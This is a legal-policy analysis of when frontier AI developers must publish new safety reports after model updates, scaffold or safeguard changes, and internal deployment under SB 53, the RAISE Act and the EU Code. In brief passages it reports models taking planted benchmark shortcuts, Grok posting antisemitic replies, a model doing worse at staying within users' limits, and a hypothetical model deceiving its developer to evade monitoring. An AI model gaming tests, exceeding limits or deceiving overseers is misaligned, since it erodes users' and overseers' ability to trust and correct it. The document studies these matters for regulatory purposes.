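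The extra training is large in absolute terms, at twice the amount at which the AI Act presumes that an entire model has systemic risk. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 58 days to complete it.

The run's 2 × 10^25 operations add 7% to training compute whatever the developer trains the model to do, but their effect on capability depends on that choice. Training the model to write better summaries in forty languages may barely change its hacking ability. Training it on hacking exercises that a program can score automatically may improve that ability a great deal, because pre-training has already taught the model how software works and the new training can concentrate on using that knowledge.

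Much smaller training runs can matter too. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a set of 6,000 examples was enough to produce broad misbehaviour. Fine-tuning a model with 10^12 weights on that many examples of 500 tokens each would take about 2 × 10^19 operations, using the rule of thumb of about six operations per weight for each token. That is less than a ten-millionth of the original training in this example.

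Compute is still useful as a signal to run tests because a developer knows the figure before training begins and an auditor can check it against the company's records. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues make it one possible trigger for lighter evaluations.

### Four imagined updates

A large frontier developer sells a model in California, New York and the EU and has signed the Code. It makes four separate changes to the model's weights, each to the version it last reported on.

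**A bug fix.** The developer briefly fine-tunes the model to stop it from writing dates in the wrong format, and tests show no other change. No plausible reading of "substantially modified" covers this, and the developer's reasons for accepting the model's risks are unaffected. If the bug had instead prevented the model from using its coding tools properly, fixing it might make the model much more capable, and the developer couldn't rule out a new report so easily.

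Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse more hacking requests, and its refusal rate on a test set rises from 80% to 95%. Under the state laws, this could be a substantial modification in the ordinary sense, and neither law exempts changes that make a model safer. If "substantial" is read in terms of catastrophic risk, however, the old report is still fair, if slightly pessimistic. Under the Code, a material change in the model's propensities is one of the grounds for an update, but this change strengthens the signatory's justification. The developer probably doesn't need a new report under either state law or the Code, provided it has checked for side effects.

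Suppose a **large reinforcement-learning run** adds the 2 × 10^25 operations from the previous example and raises the model's success rate on hacking tasks from 30% to 54% in a single update. This is a substantial modification under both the ordinary meaning of the words and the risk-based reading. The developer could avoid a report only by arguing that its own framework ultimately determines what counts as substantial, which is a weak argument when a dangerous ability has increased this much. The Code also clearly requires an updated report, because it lists this kind of post-training as a ground for one.

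**A new modality.** A developer trains a text-only model to produce realistic speech. A transparency report must list the kinds of output a model supports, so the old report is now incomplete. That is a good argument for a new report, but the state laws don't specify that every change to a listed fact is substantial. The argument would be weaker if the model had only learned to accept spoken input, because the list covers output. Under the Code, adding speech is a material change in capabilities, and it may affect the risk of harmful manipulation because a convincing voice could make a deceptive conversation more effective. The developer probably needs a new report under both the state laws and the Code, although it could contest this if its tests showed no added risk.

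| Update | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Clear: no report | Clear: no report | Clear: no update |
| Safety fine-tune | Uncertain: probably no report | Uncertain: probably no report, unless the state office defines the term more broadly | Uncertain: probably no update |
| Large reinforcement-learning run with a 24-point gain in hacking | Clear: new report by deployment | Clear: new report by deployment | Clear: full assessment and updated report before release |
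| New modality (speech output) | Uncertain: probably a new report | Uncertain: probably a new report | Uncertain: probably an update, depending on the effect on manipulation risk |

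## Can a model change materially while its weights stay the same?

A developer can change what a model does without new training, by changing its tools, scaffold, inference compute, system prompt or filters. With a terminal, for example, the model can run the code it writes, read the error messages and try again. Longer memory lets it use information from the first hour of a task in the tenth hour.

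### Two scores on the same day

On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The lower score came from the Standard harness (a harness is the scaffolding in which a tester runs a model), which is the same for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

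Those are the best scores on each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter, so the harness still accounts for a gap of about 36 points. The reasoning setting also mattered on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting. On the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

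OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so that score is probably closer to what its customers get.

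### More compute for hacking tasks

AISI has found similar effects on cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the longest task a model can complete four times out of five. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. In a separate study of simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

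*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the source of these results, gives some reasons for caution. It used data from cyber tests in which the model learned whether it had completed the task. A real attacker can often tell whether a break-in has worked, but may not get such clear feedback. The value of extra compute also depends on the task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

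Whether a safety report stays accurate after a token limit rises depends largely on the budget the developer used in testing. If the chat company tested version 4 with 2.5 million tokens per task and later let customers use 50 million, its report could greatly understate what version 4 can now do. The report would still be accurate if the company had tested with 50 million from the start. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance as a function of compute, which would show readers the likely effect of a higher limit.

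Changing the scaffold can also produce large differences in performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled comparison on a benchmark for AI assistants, found that the scaffold alone moved one Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software engineering benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own coding product.

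However, a new scaffold doesn't always change how a model behaves. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often models took planted shortcuts that raised their scores without solving the task. When the researchers moved two models from their usual scaffolds to a shared one, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. With about 100 matched comparisons per model, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that every new scaffold makes a model behave worse.

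*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that researchers run a model in several scaffolds if they want to evaluate the underlying model, but says they can treat the model and its scaffold as one system if they want to evaluate what a company has deployed. The state laws leave developers a similar choice about what to report on.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model "sharing identical model weights". The general public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Vetted individuals and organizations can use Mythos, in which Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards.

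Fable's cyber safeguards use a probe to examine the model's internal activations during every conversation. The probe passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. These classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. With the safeguards off, Mythos wrote a complete working exploit against a component of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials.

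Anthropic didn't publish separate cyber capability scores for Fable, so there is no direct measurement of the gap. The Firefox test also left out some of the defences a real attacker would face. Still, the public gets a model with roughly the hacking ability of an older one, even though its weights can do much more, and Anthropic could make more of that ability available by switching off a classifier.

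Companies also adjust safeguards for ordinary commercial reasons. When Anthropic released the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it said it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively and was working to block fewer harmless requests. A better classifier can do this without letting more attacks through, but raising the threshold for blocking may let through more attacks along with more harmless requests. The weights would be identical in either case, and a customer would notice only that the service refused less often.

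### Grok's sixteen hours

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the model accidentally restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours. By testing different versions of them, xAI identified three lines responsible for the behaviour. These lines instructed Grok to be blunt and unafraid to offend, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts instead of declining to answer.

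xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that Wccftech reproduced. The company removed the old code and restructured the system. Willison (2025) reported that days later xAI again used prompt changes, this time to correct its newer model, Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's views when users asked for its own views.

The evidence that the weights played no part comes from xAI. Musk had promoted another Grok update a few days earlier, and outsiders couldn't easily separate the effects of the two changes. But xAI's explanation is plausible, because the problem appeared within hours of the code change, and a model trained to follow instructions will often follow bad ones.

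SB 53 wasn't yet in force, and hateful posts fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. The Code requires signatories to consider hateful and radicalising content when listing possible systemic risks, so a similar episode might be relevant under it. But the Code's deadline for deliberate changes would be hard to apply, because xAI apparently meant to update its software but not to restore the old instructions. A company that fixed such a mistake in 16 hours would also finish long before it could complete a full risk assessment.

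### How the Code treats changes outside the weights

The Code covers changes that leave the weights the same, because Measure 7.6 lists tools, inference compute and integrations. The chat company would therefore have to reconsider its report if it gave version 4 a terminal and twenty times as many tokens.

Samwald and colleagues don't mention removing a safeguard in that list, but the list isn't exhaustive. If the company accepted version 4's risks because a filter blocks hacking requests, removing the filter undermines its case for accepting them. Another part of the Code, on when a signatory must reassess its whole framework, mentions safeguards that become materially less effective.

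A signatory can make fewer updates by anticipating such changes. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, for tests that missed some of a model's abilities, and for safeguards that someone deactivates. If the company had tested version 4 with a terminal, a strong scaffold and a large token budget, and had still found the risks acceptable, offering the terminal to customers later might not undermine its reasoning.

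### Weights or product?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead refer to a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If "model" means the weights, neither state requires a transparency report when the chat company adds the terminal, raises the token limit and removes the filter. If it means the model as the company offers it, any of those changes might require one.

A developer could argue that a model changes materially only when its weights change. SB 53's definitions depend on how a developer trained the model, and developers don't train a system prompt or a token limit. The act's compute clause lists "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the weights, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those already named. The developer could add that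 SB 53 lacks SB 1047's list of tools and safeguards.

The list may name changes that use a lot of computing power because it appears in a clause about counting computing power. The definition of an AI model also suggests that a model is more than its weights. It describes a system that varies in its level of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. A stored file of weights can't infer anything until software runs it, and how autonomously it acts depends heavily on the scaffold.

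The best textual evidence for the product reading may be the act's separate definition of a "model weight" as a parameter "in a frontier model" that "helps determine" the outputs. This implies that a model includes more than its weights. Legislators also named the weights when they meant only the weights. For example, one type of critical safety incident involves unauthorized modification of "the model weights" that leads to death or injury. The reporting duty instead refers to a modified version of the model, and a court could reasonably conclude that legislators chose the broader word on purpose.

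Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a model can change while its weights stay the same. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) asked what testing xAI had done before an update in May 2025, after which "the model" engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI had blamed that episode on an unauthorized change and promised better review of Grok's prompts. The letter used "model" for what people encounter on X, while xAI's July statement distinguished the chatbot from the language model underneath.

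The product reading needs some limits. SB 53 defines deployment to include offering a model for "combination with other software", so not everything that runs alongside a model can be part of the model. Customers also choose many settings themselves. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and it would be strange to count each level as a modified version. A sensible product reading would cover only changes to what the developer offers, such as a higher limit or a new default, and those changes would still have to be substantial.

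The product reading seems better for things the developer routinely supplies with the model, such as its default system prompt and built-in safeguards. It also suits the purpose of the transparency report, because catastrophic risk depends on what people can do with the service. The weights reading is stronger for an optional tool in a separate product, because such a tool looks more like other software. No court has ruled on this question, and a developer could reasonably argue for the weights reading.

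A large developer can state in its framework whether it considers a model materially changed when its weights stay the same. In New York, a framework that doesn't mention tools or safeguards may be too vague.

Anthropic avoided the problem with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 by publishing one system card for both and identifying which configuration it tested in each section. At launch, that card can serve as the report under either reading. It would be less useful if Anthropic later released a third configuration to the public with safeguards between those of the first two.

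### When a developer removes a safeguard it relied on

Suppose the chat company concludes in its report on version 4 that the cyber risk is low because a filter blocks hacking requests. Three months later the company removes the filter, decides that the model itself hasn't changed, and leaves the old report on its website.

The report was true when the company published it but now seems out of date, and subdivision (c) doesn't separately require the company to keep it current. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that it made its statement three months ago and that leaving a page online doesn't repeat the statement.

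That argument is reasonable for a dated document that describes the service at launch. It is much weaker if the report has no date and describes the filter in the present tense, because a visitor would assume it describes the current service. If the company links to the report when it advertises the unfiltered version, it is arguably repeating a claim it knows is false. The report could also have been misleading from the start if the company already planned to remove the filter and didn't say so.

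Whether a report stays accurate also depends on whether its tests were run with safeguards. If Anthropic removed Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, its Firefox result for Mythos would remain accurate because that test was run without safeguards, but its conclusion that Fable gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 would become false. If a company had published only results from tests with safeguards on, readers would have no accurate measurement of the service once the safeguards were removed.

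Removing the filter could violate SB 53 even if the report misled nobody, because the company may have promised such a filter in its framework for models with version 4's capabilities. Under the Code, the company would first have to reassess the risks. If it found them unacceptable, it would have to keep the filter or find another safeguard.

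## Does a model used only inside the company, or by selected partners, need a report?

California and New York don't require a transparency report for a model that only the developer's own staff use. They usually require one when the developer gives selected partners access, unless those partners are mainly testing the model or helping to develop it. In the EU, some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, but how much is debatable.

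Suppose the chat company has trained version 5, and 400 of its engineers use it to write code for three months while customers still get version 4.1. SB 53 doesn't require a public report for this use, because the company's engineers aren't third parties in any ordinary sense. The definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces also list a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as separate sources of catastrophic risk, so legislators evidently thought a company could use a model without deploying it.

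| Law | What counts as release | The developer's own use | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software | Doesn't count | Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Using the model, or making it foreseeably available to third parties | Counts | Training or developing the model, evaluating any frontier model, and complying with the law |
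| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | The same as SB 53 | Doesn't count | The same as SB 53 |
| AI Act | First supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity | Counts in some cases | Research, development and prototyping before release |

### Who is a third party?

SB 53 doesn't define "third party". It defines an affiliate as a person who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, but the definitions use the term only in the revenue test for large developers. An affiliate is a separate legal person, so on a literal reading a company deploys a model when it gives an affiliate access. The company could reply that the act treats the whole group as one business because it combines the group's revenue.

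The answer probably depends on what the affiliate does with the model. If a subsidiary employs some of the engineers who build the chat service, their access is hard to distinguish from internal use. A sister company that runs a bank and uses version 5 to assess loans looks much more like an outside customer. The company has a slightly better argument under New York's text, which defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

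A contractor may also be a separate person. SB 53 excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which covers a firm hired to rate version 5's answers or attack its safeguards. The exclusion doesn't cover a contractor who uses version 5 to prepare the company's payroll, so the company would have to argue that someone doing its work on its own systems isn't a third party. That seems sensible, since otherwise giving one temporary accountant access could require a public report. The argument would be weak if the contractor could also use the model for other clients.

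The easiest case is a customer that pays for access to a preview. SB 53 sets no minimum number of users and has no exception for previews, so the company needs a report by the time the first such customer gets access. The customer's feedback may help the engineers, but the customer is paying to use the model for its own work.

That early report may be the only one. If the company releases the same version to the public six months later, the model is no longer new and nobody has modified it. SB 53 then arguably requires no second report, although the number of people who could misuse the model may have grown from a few dozen to millions.

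A security partner that both uses and tests the model is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital group uses version 5 to search its own software for flaws, and sends the company a monthly note on the model's mistakes. The main purpose is to protect the hospitals, so this is deployment. If a testing firm runs 500 hacking exercises for the company and happens to fix a flaw in its own website, the main purpose is evaluation. In a closer case, a court could look at who pays whom, how the partner spends its time, and whether the contract requires a test report.

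The exclusion covers only developing or evaluating "the frontier model", meaning the one the partner receives. A partner that uses version 5 to test another company's model is a user. If the testing firm finishes its exercises and keeps version 5 for its ordinary work, the company owes a report from then on. In a programme with fifty partners, the company owes a report if even one of them is mainly a user.

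### What California receives instead

Large frontier developers have some duties for models they use only internally. In their published frameworks, they must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets these provisions as an acknowledgment that a model can be dangerous even if only employees use it.

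SB 53 doesn't define "extensively." Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that it could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, how closely the company ties it into other systems, or how much staff rely on its output. They also doubt that companies always make a decision that can be reviewed. If five engineers try version 5 in March, fifty use it in April and 400 depend on it by June, the company may never have decided on extensive use. A framework could fix this by setting a threshold for the number of users, or by requiring a review before the model gets permission to change live software.

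Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the Office in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for these summaries. Only officials with a specific need can see them, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

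An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators replaced publication with confidential summaries in amendments meant to address opponents' concerns.

The filing date depends on the calendar, so it doesn't matter whether version 5 is new or substantially modified. This avoids arguments about the size of an update but can leave the Office with old information. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. The summary filed in March may describe a model that has since changed a great deal. The Office also receives summaries without the test data behind them.

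A bigger weakness is that the duty covers "any assessment", which naturally means an assessment if there is one. This suggests that a developer with no assessment has nothing to send. SB 53 doesn't say that developers must assess their internal models at least quarterly, though a critic could argue that a quarterly filing makes sense only if they do.

The developer might still be breaking the law, because it must follow its own framework. If the chat company promises to assess any model that more than 100 employees use, and doesn't assess version 5, it has violated the framework duty even though it had no summary to send. If it sets the threshold at 1,000 employees, it has broken neither duty. A framework that never had the company assess internal use would probably be unlawful, because it wouldn't describe an approach to assessing that risk.

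SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to file a statement that it made no assessment. If the Office receives nothing from the chat company in a quarter, it can't tell whether the company found nothing to assess, set a high threshold or ignored its framework.

Smaller frontier developers have neither of these duties. A start-up with almost no revenue could raise enough money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and use it only for its own research. Unless its revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million, it would not need a framework or have to file summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

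### New York counted internal use, then stopped

The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model as well as sharing it. A large developer would therefore have had to put its safety protocol and safeguards in place, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol, before its own staff used version 5 in their work. It could not have used the model at all if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

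The first RAISE Act's definition of deployment excluded training or developing "the frontier model" and evaluating that model "or other frontier models" (New York State Senate). Because the exclusion mentioned other models only for evaluation, on a close reading, using version 5 to help build version 6 counted as deployment, while using it to test version 6 did not. The Act would therefore have covered one of the internal uses that worry researchers most.

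The March 2026 amendment removed the developer's own use from the definition and adopted California's wording. The framework and a confidential summary every three months are still required. New York's rules on the summary are slightly stricter than California's, because the new state office must agree to any other schedule. Under the New York State Senate text, the office may also share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's equivalent clause, which Counsel Stack reproduces, mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries.

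New York copied the phrase "any assessment", so its law has the same gap when a developer makes no assessment. Kwon and Casper add that large developers must register with the office and renew the registration every two years. The state can therefore learn which companies to ask about internal models, but not which models they have.

### When internal use counts in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. A model can be placed on the market even if it is supplied "free of charge". According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union.

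Matteo Pistillo argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act covers many internal models. An engineer can do little with bare weights, so a company has to add an interface, tools and permissions before its staff can use a model. In his view, this makes the model part of an AI system. When staff start using the system, the company has put it into service, and recital 97 then treats the model as being on the market. Kwon and Casper accept this argument.

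However, recital 97 also exempts a provider's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* shows that the Commission's guidelines likewise list internal use as a way of placing a model on the market only when the process is essential to a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the Union.

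Using version 5 to decide which users to ban would probably count because it would affect people's rights, but using it to write the chat company's office newsletter wouldn't. Programming is harder to classify. The company could say that version 5 only helps its engineers work faster and that the service would run without it. That argument is less convincing if version 5 writes most of the code and the company no longer has enough engineers to maintain the service by hand.

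However, recital 97 also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Since nearly every frontier model has systemic risk, this arguably removes the exemption for internal processes. A company could answer that the "relevant" obligations are those that apply once a model is on the market, and that a recital can't extend the Act beyond its articles. Both readings are plausible, but if internal use of version 5 counts as placing it on the market, a signatory owes a Model Report before that use begins.

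It also matters where the model is used. Pistillo gives the example of a developer that lets staff in its EU offices use an internal system. If only engineers in California use version 5, that is hard to describe as use "in the Union". He notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret those words.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before release, as well as models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks the second exclusion is narrow because the Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research can include full-scale production. By that analogy, training a deliberately flawed model to study how it fails counts as scientific research, but using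 version 5 to build a better commercial model doesn't, because the aim is to develop a product.

### Early notice and the Code

The Commission may learn of a model long before it receives a Model Report, because Article 52 requires the provider to notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the compute threshold. If the chat company plans to train version 5 with 3 × 10^26 operations, it knows this before the run begins. On 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would take about 87 days, so the notice would be due more than ten weeks before training ended.

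The provider uses the notice to tell the European Commission that the model exists, and may argue in it that the model poses no systemic risk, but the notice isn't a safety report. It is unclear whether a company must send one for a model it never intends to release. The Commission says in one part of its FAQ that providers must notify it when "developing" such a model, and in another that they must do so for models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that planned only internal use could point out that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service.

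The Code covers the period before release in more detail. Signatories must assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, and under Measure 4.2 they may proceed with its development or use only if they find its risks acceptable. The Model Report must describe how the signatory has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

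But the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. Until then, as Kwon and Casper note, the AI Office mainly has the signatory's general framework, which doesn't contain test results for a particular internal model. According to Orrick, the Commission had promised to clarify what providers must do during development, but the guidelines offer no significant explanation.

The Code may cover an internal update to a model already on sale better than it covers a new model. The Model Report has to describe every version in use, and the Code's definition of use includes use by the signatory. So if the chat company's engineers used an unreleased version 4.2, the report on version 4 should arguably describe it, and a dangerous new ability in version 4.2 could require the company to update that report. But version 5, which has its own pre-training run, might have no report.

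### Four models from 2026

In 2026 OpenAI internally deployed a long-horizon model, one built to work on a single task for a long time, and then paused its use. Based on these documented facts, California did not require a public report, provided no outside party had access to the model for its own work.

The use was probably also extensive enough for OpenAI's framework duties to apply, since companies don't usually announce a pause in a handful of tests, but that depends on how OpenAI interprets "extensively". If OpenAI assessed catastrophic risk before the rollout or when deciding to pause, it had to include that assessment in a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The summary is confidential, so outsiders can't check. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report a pause itself. OpenAI would have owed an incident report if, for example, the model had deceived the company to get around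 its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and this had happened outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that did worse in internal tests at staying within users' limits. Cancelling the release meant the model wasn't deployed, so California didn't require a transparency report. Giving the model to outside evaluators wouldn't have changed that. If OpenAI's staff also used the model for their own work beyond testing, any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use should have been included in a summary.

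In the EU, the answer depends on facts that can't be established from the model's name alone. If OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, sold GPT-6 Astra in the EU and used the newer version internally, the Model Report on GPT-6 Astra should arguably cover both. A greater tendency to exceed limits is a change in propensities, which can be a ground for an update. OpenAI could reply that its justification for accepting the risks concerned the version customers had, and that withholding the newer version from them was the right response to the test results.

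In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Readers can't use, modify or copy the model, so California required no transparency report for the manuscripts. If OpenAI had let outside mathematicians put their own problems to the model, that would probably have counted as deploying it, unless the mathematicians' main purpose was to test it.

The AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Proving theorems is scientific research, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers its model. But it wouldn't cover a general model that also helped OpenAI's engineers or was due to become a product, and the manuscripts don't show which kind of model it was.

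Claude Mythos Preview is different because Anthropic's selected partners used it. Pistillo cites several passages on internal deployment from its system card. SB 53 gives restricted releases no special status. If the partners used the model mainly to find flaws in their own software, Anthropic deployed it and owed a report by the time they got access. If they were mainly testing it for Anthropic, as AISI did, no report was due. The card's existence doesn't show which view Anthropic took, since Anthropic may publish a card voluntarily. A card with the required contents could serve as the transparency report.

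The AI Act also has no exception for models supplied to only a few customers. Supplying the model to one partner in the EU for business use would place it on the market, even if the partner paid nothing. If every partner was outside the EU, Anthropic might not yet have had to send a Model Report.

### Should developers report on internal models?

The best argument for reporting is that the risk can begin before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and METR estimated in 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, in figures Pistillo quotes. A transparency report published at launch may therefore come after months of internal use.

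Internal models may also be riskier to use than the released versions. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often give staff "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with any request. A company may let an internal model read its private code, change experimental software and start training runs, which it wouldn't let a customer's chatbot do. Users and journalists may notice when something goes wrong with a public model, but outsiders don't see an internal one.

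AI systems may also come to build their successors. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If an internal model introduced a subtle flaw into the training of the next model, the flaw's source might be missing from the next model's report. Outsiders also have no say in the internal decisions that affect how soon more capable models reach the public.

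The first argument against requiring a report is secrecy. A public report on version 5 would reveal the company's capabilities to competitors months before launch, and it could show thieves which weights are worth stealing. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but the developer might have to redact nearly everything of interest from a report on a secret model.

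Frequent reporting would also be a burden. Engineers may retrain an internal model daily, make several variants and discard most of them. Requiring a new report for each substantial change would take up the time of the people who test for danger. It could discourage useful safety research, such as testing a model without its refusals to find out its full capabilities.

A report on an unfinished model may soon be wrong. For example, results from the weaker early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview could have falsely reassured its partners.

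These objections are much stronger against public reports than against confidential ones. California and New York already have secure channels, so a competitor wouldn't learn anything from a fuller filing unless it leaked. The burden is modest if developers file on a fixed schedule instead of after each change. An unfinished model's test results may not predict what customers will get, but they are relevant to the staff and systems the model works with now.

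Confidential reporting on internal models seems justified, but the current summaries are too weak. A developer can avoid sending a summary by not assessing the model, and one that does assess it only has to send its own summary of the results. The case for publishing a full report on every internal model is much less convincing, particularly for models that staff are only beginning to test.

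## Who can overrule a developer that calls an update minor?

In California and New York, a developer's judgment that an update is minor stands unless the state's attorney general sues and persuades a court that it was wrong. New York also has a new office that can write rules limiting the developer's discretion. In the EU, the Commission can investigate the developer, restrict the model and impose a fine, which the developer can contest before the Court of Justice. As of early December 2026, no regulator or attorney general appears to have publicly accused a developer of failing to report on an update.

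Suppose the chat company releases version 4.1, which gained 15 percentage points on the programming tasks and 6 on the hacking tasks. The company is a large frontier developer and has signed the Code. It calls the update minor and publishes nothing, but an engineer on its safety team thinks the company was required to publish a new report.

### What California's Attorney General could allege

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under section 22757.15 of California's SB 53, as enacted. An engineer, customer or competitor could complain to the Attorney General but couldn't bring the case themselves.

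The Attorney General could allege that the company failed to publish a required report. To win, the state would have to prove that version 4.1 was "substantially modified", and the court would have to interpret that undefined phrase. SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which should help the state in a close case. The company would probably answer that the programming gain has little to do with catastrophic risk and that a 6-point gain on the hacking tests could be chance.

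A claim that the company broke its own framework avoids the argument about the statutory phrase, but it is much harder to win if the framework requires a report only after a "material" change. The breach can be purely procedural. If the framework requires a safety committee to review every update and nobody sent version 4.1 to the committee, the company is liable even if the update was minor.

The third possible claim is that the company made a materially false or misleading statement. Publishing nothing is not a statement, so the Attorney General would need something the company had said, such as an assertion in a release note that version 4.1 "poses no additional cyber risk" or that the company had followed its framework.

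The act's protection for reasonable good-faith statements applies only to this third claim. If the company's engineers ran the hacking tests several times and honestly concluded that the gain was noise, the release note is probably protected. If the company believed the note but had run no tests, it would struggle to show that the note was reasonable.

A company that omits a required report can't rely on this protection, even if it honestly judged the update to be minor. Its good faith could still reduce the penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

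### How much a violation costs in California

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million cutoff and a much smaller share for the largest developers. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a missing report counts as one violation or as a new one every day, or whether the Attorney General can collect separately for the missing report and the broken framework when both result from the same decision. The company would certainly argue that it committed only one violation.

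The penalty may matter less to the company than the publicity. A lawsuit would draw attention to test results the company had not published, and the public might learn more from the evidence than it would have from the report.

SB 53's penalty section, 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report on a substantially modified model breaks the law but faces no penalty under SB 53. The state might instead sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices and allows court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law in place. But the developer could reply that legislators deliberately left smaller companies out of the penalty section, and it is unclear which side would win.

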